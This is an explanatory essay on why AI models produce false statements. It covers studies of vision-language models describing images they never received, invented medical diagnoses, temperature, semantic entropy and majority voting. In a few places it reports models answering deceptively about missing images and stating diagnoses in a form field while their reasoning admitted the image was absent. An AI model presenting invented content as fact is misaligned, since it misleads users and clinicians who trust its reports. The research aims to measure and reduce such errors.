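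Another, older explanation for hallucinated voices is that people mistake their own inner speech for someone else's. Wilkinson (2014) reviews the evidence for this in *Accounting for the phenomenology and varieties of auditory verbal hallucination*. In one experiment, people read words aloud while hearing their own voice slightly distorted. Participants with schizophrenia who hallucinated were more likely than those who didn't to mistake the distorted voice for another person's. In another, most hallucinated voices stopped when people opened their mouths wide, which prevents the small speech movements that accompany inner speech.

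Wilkinson doubts that inner speech explains every case, since some voices repeat what an abuser said years before, and argues that predictive processing can allow for several causes. But where inner speech does explain the voices, the brain is treating its own output as a signal from outside. The system that drew 21.5 degrees from its prior and recorded it as a thermometer reading made the same mistake.

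Thompson objects to the idea that reality is a controlled hallucination, and considers it debatable philosophy that only looks like new science. Thompson accepts that the brain may predict sensory signals and that scientists can build testable models of how it does so, but thinks it is a mistake to equate what a person perceives with the contents of the brain's model. In Thompson's view, perception belongs to a whole animal in its surroundings, and placing it in the brain is like saying that flying happens inside a bird's wings. The summary at the top of Thompson's essay calls the idea "bad philosophy" and also objects that it is circular, because if reality is a hallucination, then so is the theory itself.

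The circularity charge doesn't account for the word "controlled", by which Clark and Seth mean that the senses tie ordinary perception to its causes. Scientists can therefore still gather evidence for or against the theory. Thompson's point about the whole animal is harder to answer, but it concerns what perception is, not when it goes wrong. Someone could agree with Thompson and still accept that the voice-hearers relied too heavily on their priors. But Thompson's view does count against extending the comparison to chatbots, because if only an animal in its surroundings can perceive, a program that receives text has no perception to go wrong.

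### Which word fits a chatbot?

Critics of the word "hallucination" have proposed at least three replacements, and each implies something different about how a chatbot produces false statements.

Seth's preferred word, "confabulation", comes from the study of memory disorders. In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader quotes the neuroscientists Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch, who define it as "honest lying". The patient fills a gap in memory with false and sometimes self-contradictory information without noticing. The reader also cites the philosopher William Hirstein, who argues that healthy people do this too when they produce an answer instead of admitting that they don't know. Another reader objects that people confabulate to make sense of their own past, a need that chatbots don't have.

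If "confabulation" is the right term, false answers should cluster where training left gaps, and the system should be unaware that it is inventing them. DeepSeek-V3 contradicted itself by giving three different birthdays for Kalai, which fits this account well. Finding a difference inside the network between true and false answers would not refute the account, because brain-imaging studies cited in the same discussion found different activity for true and false memories even when people endorsed both equally.

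In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater reject both "hallucination" and "confabulation" because these words suggest that something special happens when the output is false. They argue for "bullshit" instead, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth, unlike that of a liar, who cares about the truth and tries to hide it. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which isn't, and hold that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

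On this account, the same process produces true and false statements, and truth affects the output only to the extent that true sentences are more plausible continuations. This is a fair description of pretraining, whose objective rewards predicting text and has no separate term for truth. It fits less well once post-training rewards correct answers. It also doesn't explain why the same process gets the capital of France right and Kalai's birthday wrong, which is what a user most needs to know. The likely reason is that the capital appears in a vast number of texts and the birthday in very few.

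In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues for a third term. Students who don't know an answer will guess on a multiple-choice test, but they won't write "John Smith" for every historical figure they can't name, even though this might earn them an extra point over a school career. Alexander explains that students would be embarrassed to do this, whereas AI systems have no shame. Training rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones, so a model learns always to guess. Post-training then reduces the guessing to a level that the company finds acceptable.

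If this is right, models should give false answers less often when those answers are penalised. Alexander also thinks the model knows that its guess is probably wrong, and cites signs of deception inside models. If the model were confabulating rather than guessing, it wouldn't know this.

One of the blog's readers corrects Alexander's account of pretraining. During pretraining, a model's penalty depends on the probability it gave to the actual next word, not on whether a single guess was right. In Alexander's example, "I went out with my friend Mr.", the model does best by giving each surname a probability equal to its frequency in such sentences. A model that gave nearly all the probability to "Smith" would incur a large penalty whenever the name was Jones. Pretraining therefore does penalise a model for committing to an answer without evidence.

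The system guesses when it has to pick one word from the distribution. Alexander's story fits tests and post-training better, where a whole answer earns a mark if it is right. Kalai and colleagues complain that "I don't know" earns nothing there.

### What carries over to AI

The comparison with human hallucination works best when an AI system has relevant evidence but its expectations override that evidence. A chatbot that has the correct birthday in a document but gives a more typical one resembles the listener who reports a tone in plain noise. So does the network that added dogs to images of the Sussex campus. Collerton and colleagues point out that a person who sees a figure in an empty room also fails to see the lamp behind it. The AI systems in these examples likewise fail to register something in their input.

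A chatbot answering from memory has no evidence like the lamp that it could miss. The question shows what the user wants to know but carries no information about the date. In the calculation for the tone, the last fraction would be 1, so the question would leave the odds unchanged. The prior determines the answer, with no evidence to outweigh. "Confabulation" or "guess" describes this case better than "hallucination", depending on whether the system has any usable sign that it doesn't know.

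Charles Bonnet syndrome seems to offer a parallel for missing input, and it may be a good one for vision models that describe images they never received. It is a weaker parallel for a chatbot asked about a birthday. The patient's visual system developed with a constant supply of signals from the eyes and reacts to their loss. The chatbot never had a channel that supplied people's birthdays when they were needed, so it has no loss to compensate for.

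The syndrome also shows that producing an unsupported detail is different from treating it as true, a distinction that the claim about AI misses. The patients' brains produce detailed images without support from the eyes, but the patients don't believe what they see because they have other evidence, such as knowing that dragons don't exist. A chatbot that states a false date as fact has both produced an unsupported detail and presented it as true. Research on eyesight may help to explain why the chatbot produces the detail, but it can't explain why the chatbot presents it as true.

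## What do AI models do when the expected input is missing?

Developers train vision-language models to answer questions about pictures. If a user asks about a picture but doesn't attach one, the model lacks the evidence it normally uses. If it then samples from its prior, it should describe a picture anyway. The description should be typical for that kind of question, and the details should vary between attempts.

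### Descriptions of absent images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, Stanford University, 2026) tested this with Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" There are ten questions in each of 20 categories, which range from chest X-rays to birds, circuit diagrams and number plates. The researchers asked models each question without an image, and GPT-5 judged whether the answer mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. An answer that did neither counted as a "mirage", the paper's term for a model's confident description of an image or other input that it never received.

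The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues then told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a kind of instruction common in AI evaluations. With this instruction, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

The descriptions were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas number plate as BYR 3342 and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro identified the language of a newspaper as Spanish at one reasoning setting and Chinese at another. The answers were confident but inconsistent, like the birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai.

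A question about "this chest X-ray" implies that there is one, so the models had misleading evidence about their input as well as a missing image. Asadi and colleagues found that the companies' chat apps noticed missing images more often than the same models did when programs called them directly. But when the researchers added the words "Number of attachments: 1", the apps produced mirages at similar rates.

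Newer models also answer questions about the wrong picture. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, gave 14 models the right picture a quarter of the time, and otherwise a black image or a picture that had nothing to do with the question. Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing uncertainty on 76% of the black or unrelated images, and GPT-5.4 on 97%. (Miah and colleagues report these as 57.3% and 72.6% of all inputs, where the maximum is 75%.)

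These rates are probably too high, because a correct description of the unrelated picture would also count as a mirage. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that also had a caption of the picture the model received. The judge found mirages in 45% of the answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, gave to black or unrelated images. For the same model, the figure from Miah and colleagues works out at 98%. Human labellers confirmed only about 60% of the mirages the caption-aided judge flagged, so even its count was too high.

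### Which image does the model assume?

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, including a brain scan, a heart trace and a photograph of a mole. They asked 200 times for each kind, using a prompt that said there was one attachment. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases outnumbered them overall. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

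Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation. Training pairs each question with the right image, so nothing in training determines what the model does without one. They suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that its training makes likely:

$$p(a\mid q,\varnothing)=\int p(a\mid q,v)\,\hat{p}(v\mid q)\,dv$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is the answer, $v$ is an image and $\varnothing$ means there is no image. $\hat{p}(v\mid q)$ is the model's prior over images for that question. For example, if 30% of the images that usually come with a question about a mole would lead the model to answer "melanoma", it should give that answer 30% of the time when there is no image.

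This is sampling from a prior, but the prior describes images in the training data, not patients. Images tend to be included in that data because they show something noteworthy, which would explain why Gemini 3 Pro leaned towards serious diseases. However, Ahmed and colleagues assume the averaging and did not observe it inside a model. They also approximate the average by the single most likely image, which would give the same answer every time instead of a range of answers.

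*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026), a study at Carnegie Mellon University, found both patterns. Vohra asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose a missing chest X-ray, brain scan or picture of a mole, again telling them that there was one attachment. The prompt either gave no information about the patient or included one of 12 combinations of age, sex and race, such as "I am a 65-year-old white man." Each model answered each prompt 100 times, for a total of 11,700 responses.

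The models invented a diagnosis in 18% of cases and declined to give one in the other 82%, according to the university's account of the study (Sapio (2026), *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*). But the rates Vohra reports suggest that GPT-5.4 produced roughly nine in ten of the invented diagnoses. Claude declined every time for 30 of the 36 combinations of patient and image type, and Gemini rarely invented anything.

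GPT-5.4's answers usually varied among several outcomes. When a 32-year-old white man asked about a chest X-ray, for example, it diagnosed a collapsed lung 54% of the time. Its answers were more consistent for young Black patients, whom it diagnosed with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 77% of the time.

Claude's answers about moles were the most concentrated. It declined all 100 times when the prompt gave no patient details, but diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses for the 65-year-old white man. These details are real evidence, because melanoma is more common in older white people and sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans. Vohra therefore can't tell whether the models had learned a bias or an accurate picture of who gets which disease.

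The prevalence of melanoma cannot justify a 94% rate, however. Vohra used a setting that makes a model pick words according to its unaltered probabilities, so Claude was giving "melanoma" a probability of about 94%. Sapio cites an estimate that fewer than one mole in 10,000 becomes melanoma. People presumably ask about moles that look worse than average, but this is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

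Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a system that is nearly certain, has no image and is very probably wrong. But when Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", Claude declined all 100 times. In the same test, GPT-5.4's most common diagnosis for a 65-year-old woman who described herself as brown was the same with either word, at 62% with one and 65% with the other. Claude's answer seems to have depended on a particular combination of words, so it is hard to explain as a settled belief about the skin of older white men.

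### Right answers without images

A model can correctly answer questions about a picture it never received. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and divided each model's accuracy without the images by its accuracy with them. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99% and was generally highest for medical ones.

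Some of the score that models keep without images comes from lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, so random guessing would get about half of them right. On MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 76% with images, and random guessing would score about 25%, or a third of that.

Asadi and colleagues' counts of correct answers for three of the benchmarks also imply lower figures for the share of accuracy that models kept without images, between 47% and 75%. For example, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 microscopy questions (32%) correctly without images and 68.8% with them. The images therefore added more to its score than it achieved without them, although the paper states that the opposite held for every model and benchmark. The counts may come from separate runs.

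Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. Although the model could not process the X-rays, it outscored every leading vision model in the comparison on questions it had not seen, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

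It must have learned regularities in how the questions and answer options are worded. Nobody can diagnose a particular patient from the wording of an exam question, so this result shows that the benchmark's questions give away their answers. That is separate from Phantom-0's finding that models invent images. The same model can do both, using the wording as some evidence for the right option and then justifying its choice with invented details of an X-ray it never received.

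Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is worse than picking at random from five options. The drop is less damning than it sounds because the cleaning keeps only questions that the models got wrong without images, so a model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero.

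Leaky questions may also teach models to ignore images. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible one that doesn't. The difference in their average training penalty is

$$H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)$$

where $H(A\mid Q)$ is the entropy of the answer for someone who knows only the question, and $H(A\mid Q,V)$ is what remains once they also see the image. Suppose that a dataset asks "Is there a fracture?" and the answer is yes 90% of the time. A model that never looks at the X-ray can give "yes" a probability of 90%, and its penalty will be at most 0.47 bits per question higher than that of a model that reads every X-ray perfectly. If the answer is yes 99% of the time, the most it can lose is 0.08 bits. Training then has little to separate the two models.

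### Telling the model that the image is missing

Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 on benchmark questions with the images removed. In one condition, they didn't mention the missing image. In the other, they said it had been removed and told the model to take its best guess. The model was less accurate on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better in 23 subjects when the missing image wasn't mentioned, better in five when told to guess, and equally well in two.

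This result is odd because the model had the same question and no image in both conditions, and the extra sentence was true. A system that chose its most probable answer from a fixed prior would have scored the same in both. Asadi and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1 reasons cautiously from what the question contains when told to guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it proceeds as though an image were present.

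A simpler possible explanation is that, if the model saw similar benchmark questions during training, it may recall more of what it learned when the prompt resembles them. Mentioning a missing image makes the prompt resemble them less. This fits another of the paper's findings, that Gemini 3 Pro became more accurate when the prompt named the benchmark. The guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, so the missing-image sentence was not the only difference between the conditions.

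Under either explanation, a lack of grounding can't explain the drop, because the model had no image in either condition. It can explain why any image the model described was invented. The experiment is a weak test of the calibration view, since the model couldn't abstain. But it does illustrate Kalai and colleagues' complaint about how tests are scored. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would give GPT-5.1 a higher mark for answering as though it had the image than for treating the image as missing and guessing.

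A better test of the calibration view would change what training rewards, then leave the image out and see whether the model still answers. OpenAI did something close to this for GPT-5. According to its safety report, it gave the model tasks that the model could not complete, including questions about missing images, and rewarded it for responding that it could not. When OpenAI then removed the images from a benchmark called CharXiv, the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for an earlier model, o3.

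Neither model had images, so grounding doesn't explain this difference either. However, the models also differ in other ways, and the test closely resembled the training. Asadi and colleagues still found high mirage rates in GPT-5, so what the model learned may not carry over well to other questions and prompts.

The improvement was also fragile. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that a later model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, was more likely than its predecessors to invent answers about missing images. OpenAI traced part of the problem to strict formatting instructions, such as "Only output an integer". Following these instructions left the model no way to report that the image was missing.

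Vohra's prompts also specified a fixed format, although the model could leave the diagnosis blank. In 62 of its 94 melanoma responses, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that the image was missing but still entered a diagnosis in the diagnosis field. A hospital computer that read only that field would receive a diagnosis with no warning that the image was missing.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly by retraining Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples. When they used only questions with the right image, its mirage rate on black and unrelated images rose from 45% to 96%. Every example had rewarded an answer, which made the model even less likely to decline.

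They then added black images to the training, with "decline" as the correct response. The model stopped producing mirages for black images but still did so for 92% of unrelated pictures. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about genuine images left the overall mirage rate at 77%. The rate fell to 6% only when the training included both black images and unrelated pictures, but the model then also refused more questions it could have answered.

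The model seems to have learned to decline the kinds of input it had practised on, but not to check in general whether it had evidence. Teaching it to decline gave it no new information about any case, which favours the calibration view. But to decline when shown the wrong chest X-ray, the model must compare the X-ray with the question, which is a matter of grounding. When Ahmed and colleagues tested their full method on this model, they found mirages for 0.4% of black images but 24% of wrong pictures from the right field.

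Models can often detect a bad input when asked to. GPT-5.4 initially answered 97% of the black or unrelated images without expressing uncertainty. When Miah and colleagues told the models to classify the image before answering, GPT-5.4 treated about 24% of the black or unrelated images as relevant.

How much a model's answers vary is a poor guide to whether it has the right image. Miah and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B each question repeatedly and measured how widely the meanings of its answers varied. This measure ranked a randomly chosen unrelated image as more suspicious than a relevant one about 61% of the time, where 50% is chance. A classifier that read the model's internal activity did so 90% of the time, so the model contained information about the mismatch that the variation in its answers barely reflected.

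### What happens inside the model

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct. They wanted to know whether a model might ignore an image even when it has one. The answer alone doesn't show this, so as a proxy they asked the same question again without the image. If the model gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled its original response a mirage. If it objected that it couldn't answer without the image, they labelled the original response genuine.

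The "mirage" label is only approximate. A model might examine a healthy chest X-ray properly and report that it is normal, then give the same report without the X-ray because most X-rays are normal. Its first answer would count as a mirage even though it was based on the image.

The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a weighted sum of a network's internal activations. They paired rewordings of the same question about the same image that had received opposite labels, to stop the probes from relying on the question's topic. On radiology questions, probes of the model's main stream of activations were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the responses got 62% and 59%.

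Another kind of probe used the change in activations when the image was added, and reached 97% and 96%. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the label depends on how much the response changes when the image is removed, so the probe is measuring something close to the label.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages come from two processes. In one, the model answers from cues in the text without using visual information. In the other, it builds a false image internally and answers from that. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on the radiology questions, whose wording contains few clues to the answer. For Ovis, reading a radiology question lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.41 on average, whereas reading an MMMU-Pro question raised it by 1.20. A single probe should detect radiology mirages more easily if false images cause most of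 them and the other benchmarks mix both processes.

The evidence for this is indirect. Dividing the other benchmarks' questions by whether a person would need the image did not improve the probes. The researchers also did not test whether altering the activations changed the mirages, and they present the two processes as a hypothesis.

If models do form false images, these may have little in common with the visions of people who lose their sight. The researchers detected signs of mirages in the language part of the network, which combines information from the picture with the text, but none in the part that processes pictures. A "false image" in the language part could simply be a set of associations with the words in the question.

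### When the prompt overrides the picture

A model can also follow the text when it contradicts an image the model has been given. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that overstated the number of objects in an image, such as a request to describe four waterlilies when there were three. The models often corrected the number when there were few objects, but increasingly went along with the prompt as the number of objects grew.

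Bayes' rule would produce this pattern if the models treated the number in the prompt as information about the picture. Three waterlilies are easy to count, so the picture would outweigh the prompt, but a large group is hard to count, so the prompt would have more influence. Similarly, the listeners who expected a tone made their extra false reports when the sound was absent or very faint.

The researchers also traced some of the errors to a small number of attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the input. Switching off these heads in three models reduced the errors by at least 40% without any retraining. The heads helped to copy the prompt into the answer, so some of the errors may come from copying the prompt rather than weighing it against the picture.

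Retraining can also help. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) trained models to prefer answers that fit the image, which reduced errors of this kind without making the models worse on other visual tests. In both studies, the correct evidence was in the input from the start, and the models improved when the researchers changed how the models used it.

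## Are answers that a model gives consistently more often true?

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask the same question again. This would have shown that DeepSeek-V3 was guessing Kalai's birthday, because it gave three different dates. But asking again could also have made a guess seem more reliable, because Claude Opus 4.7 answered one prompt about a missing picture of a mole with "melanoma" nearly every time.

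The variation between attempts came from software that picks words at random according to the model's probabilities, not from a change in either model. A developer can turn that randomness down.

### Temperature

At each step, a language model gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller (2026), in *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI*, give the formula:

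$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of the $i$-th token and $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$, the software uses the probabilities the model learned. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the scores before they become probabilities, which makes the most likely token more likely. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

Fingscheidt and colleagues asked a small Llama 3 model which river flows through the German city of Braunschweig. The answer is the Oker. Suppose that a model gave these scores to three rivers (the numbers are invented):

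| River | Score | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oder (wrong) | 0.92 | 50% | 66% | 100% |
| Oker (right) | 0.41 | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| Oste (wrong) | 0 | 20% | 10% | 0% |

Halving the temperature reduces the entropy from about 1.5 bits to 1.2, but it also lowers the model's accuracy from 30% to 24%. If the Oder and the Oker swapped scores, the same change would raise accuracy from 50% to 66%.

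Fingscheidt and colleagues narrowed the real model's choices slightly differently, by excluding every token whose probability fell below a cut-off. With no cut-off, the model answered "Ocker", a misspelling of the right river. With a cut-off of 6% it answered the Oste, and with 15% it answered the Oder, then added that the Oder does not flow through Braunschweig. They see this remark as a move towards truthfulness. But favouring the most likely token reliably reduces errors only when the model's probabilities are accurate. They evidently weren't for this question, although we can't infer much from one question about how often that happens.

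### Does less randomness mean fewer false answers?

Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, argues that raising the temperature makes hallucinations more likely and lowering it makes answers more factual. In the main example, an OpenAI model was asked about the last survivor of the Titanic. It correctly named Millvina Dean at low temperatures, but at higher ones it sometimes named Violet Jessop or Eva Hart, who survived the sinking but died before Dean. This result follows from the formula when the right answer already has the highest score.

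*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) found the same pattern in a larger test. Accuracy fell for every model as the temperature rose, and some small models lost more than 60% of their accuracy. But the researchers used only questions that each model had already answered correctly, so accuracy could hardly have risen.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, did not select questions this way. Roig generated documents from a database of invented facts and asked 35 open models questions about them, running each model at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Some questions were about things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication.

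Across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, a temperature of zero gave the highest overall accuracy in 60% of cases. One of the three higher temperatures gave the lowest rate of fabrication in 53% of cases, but if temperature made no difference, this would happen about 75% of the time. Zero therefore did better than chance on both measures, and Roig reads too much into the 53% figure in concluding that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models.

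But the effect of temperature was small. With the shortest documents, a model's overall accuracy typically differed by about two percentage points between its best and worst temperatures, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70 points. With long documents, a temperature of zero made models more likely to get stuck repeating themselves.

Two smaller tests also found that temperature had little effect. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' similarity to the reference answers changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 between temperatures of 0 and 1, although the score of one older model, Falcon-7B, fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset. In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano made slightly fewer detectable errors at higher temperatures when it rewrote personal documents, but the number varied so much from case to case that the difference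 could easily be chance.

Šekrst's view therefore holds for questions that the model tends to answer correctly, which seem to be slightly more common in Roig's tests, but it fails as a general rule. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) explains that its method leaves the temperature unchanged because a lower temperature makes answers more repeatable but can't correct missing or false associations inside the model.

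It is also hard to reconcile with Šekrst's own definition, under which a hallucination occurs when the output departs markedly from the probabilities that the training data would suggest. Lowering the temperature causes such a departure. In the river example, it raises the probability of the Oder from the 50% that the model learned to 66%.

### Semantic entropy

A developer can also leave the randomness in and use it as a warning. The best-known method is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

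The software first samples several answers to the same question, usually ten at a temperature of 1. Another language model then compares them. If two answers each imply the other in the context of the question, they go into the same group, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The software then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy over the groups:

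$$SE = -\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,\log_2 P(c\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $P(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the model's answer has the meaning $c$. If a company doesn't disclose its model's probabilities, the share of sampled answers with the meaning $c$ works about as well.

For example, Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. If six answers out of ten said G12C and four said G12D, the semantic entropy would be 0.97 bits. If all ten said G12C in different words, the semantic entropy would be zero, but an entropy calculated from the exact wordings could be as high as 3.3 bits, which would wrongly suggest that the model was unsure.

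Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed over wordings rather than meanings, and 0.70 for a method that asks the model whether its answer is true.

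The software can group answers wrongly. For example, the researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and the software put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, so it flagged a correct answer as doubtful. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* addresses this by letting an answer belong partly to several groups. This improved detection in most of the paper's tests, and sampling more than about ten answers added little.

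Sampling ten answers is also slow. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) describes a detector that needs only one answer. It measures how narrowly the model's attention focuses on particular words as it writes. On a set of multi-step questions, its AUROC was 0.78, against 0.70 for semantic entropy. The comparison isn't quite fair, because van Dijk's detector was trained on answers labelled right or wrong, and semantic entropy doesn't need labels.

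Farquhar and colleagues designed their method specifically to detect "confabulations", by which they mean answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random draw could produce a different answer. The three birthdays are an example. If a model repeats a common misconception from its training data, its semantic entropy will be low, and the method will treat the misconception as reliable.

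### Errors that stay the same

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for wrong answers that a model gave with certainty even though it knew the right one. They began with trivia and search questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then framed the same questions differently, for example as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly.

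Depending on the model and the measure of certainty, between 10% and 40% of these errors had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Certainty was a worse guide to correctness after post-training. About a fifth of the base Mistral-7B model's errors had a probability of at least 50%, while about a fifth of the assistant version's errors had a probability of at least 90%.

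The same questions tended to produce confident errors in both of the settings that Simhi and colleagues tried, so these errors were not random. For the base Mistral model on trivia, the lists of such questions from the two settings overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for random samples of its errors. Of the three methods they tested for making a model abstain when it is uncertain, the one that relied on sampling several answers let through the most errors.

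The rates apply only to questions that a model could answer in another setting. In one setting, the model was told that guessing was better than not answering, so some of the errors may be guesses made because of that instruction.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers whether or not the model had learned the right answer. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning as the original answer. Across models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

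Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at detecting the varying errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54, about chance, at detecting the self-consistent ones. This failure follows partly from the definition of entropy. An answer that never changes has an entropy of about zero, so a correct answer can't have a much lower one.

Other signals did better. A classifier that used the model's internal activity scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on self-consistent errors when its training and test questions came from the same dataset. Adding the internal activity of a different model as it processed the answer raised this to between 0.81 and 0.93. The second model helps because it often makes different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

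Making a model's answers more varied doesn't seem to help correct or detect its errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) resampled answers that two open models had got confidently wrong. At temperatures up to 0.5, more than four fifths of the new answers contained the same wrong name. At 0.7, about 70% still did, and fewer than 7.1% contained the right one. At 1.0, the wrong name appeared less often, but the text became incoherent instead of correct. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) likewise found that a higher temperature produced more varied answers without consistently improving error detection.

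Most of these experiments used small open models, but much stronger models also give wrong answers consistently. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) cites a test by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. When the researchers reworded the questions without changing their meaning, 60% of the errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1.

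Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of the right answers were that consistent too. Of every 1,000 answers, 855 would then be consistent and right, and 60 consistent and wrong. A consistent answer would be right 93% of the time, only slightly more often than the 90% for all answers, but an inconsistent answer would be right only 53% of the time. If the real figures are anything like this, inconsistency is a strong warning that an answer may be wrong, but a user has little more reason to trust a consistent answer than any other answer from the model.

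### Majority votes

Developers often sample several answers and keep the most common one, and some also train models on the result. The case for this goes back to a theorem published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, which *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) applies to language models. If a question has two possible answers, and each of $n$ independent votes is right with probability $p$, then the majority of an odd number of votes is right with probability

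$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If five votes are each 60% likely to be right, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each is only 40% likely to be right, the majority is right 32% of the time. With 101 votes, these figures become about 98% and 2%. Like lowering the temperature, voting therefore makes the system's most probable answer more probable, whether or not it is true.

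The formula applies to one question at a time, and a model that does well on average can still be wrong more often than right on many questions. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, repeatedly judge whether coding work met particular requirements. The model was wrong in most of nine attempts on about a fifth of the requirements. On those requirements, a single judgement was right 10.5% of the time, and the majority of three was right 6.5% of the time.

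Bahuguna measured the same effect on 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, using 64 samples per question. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9%, and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%. But it lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama.

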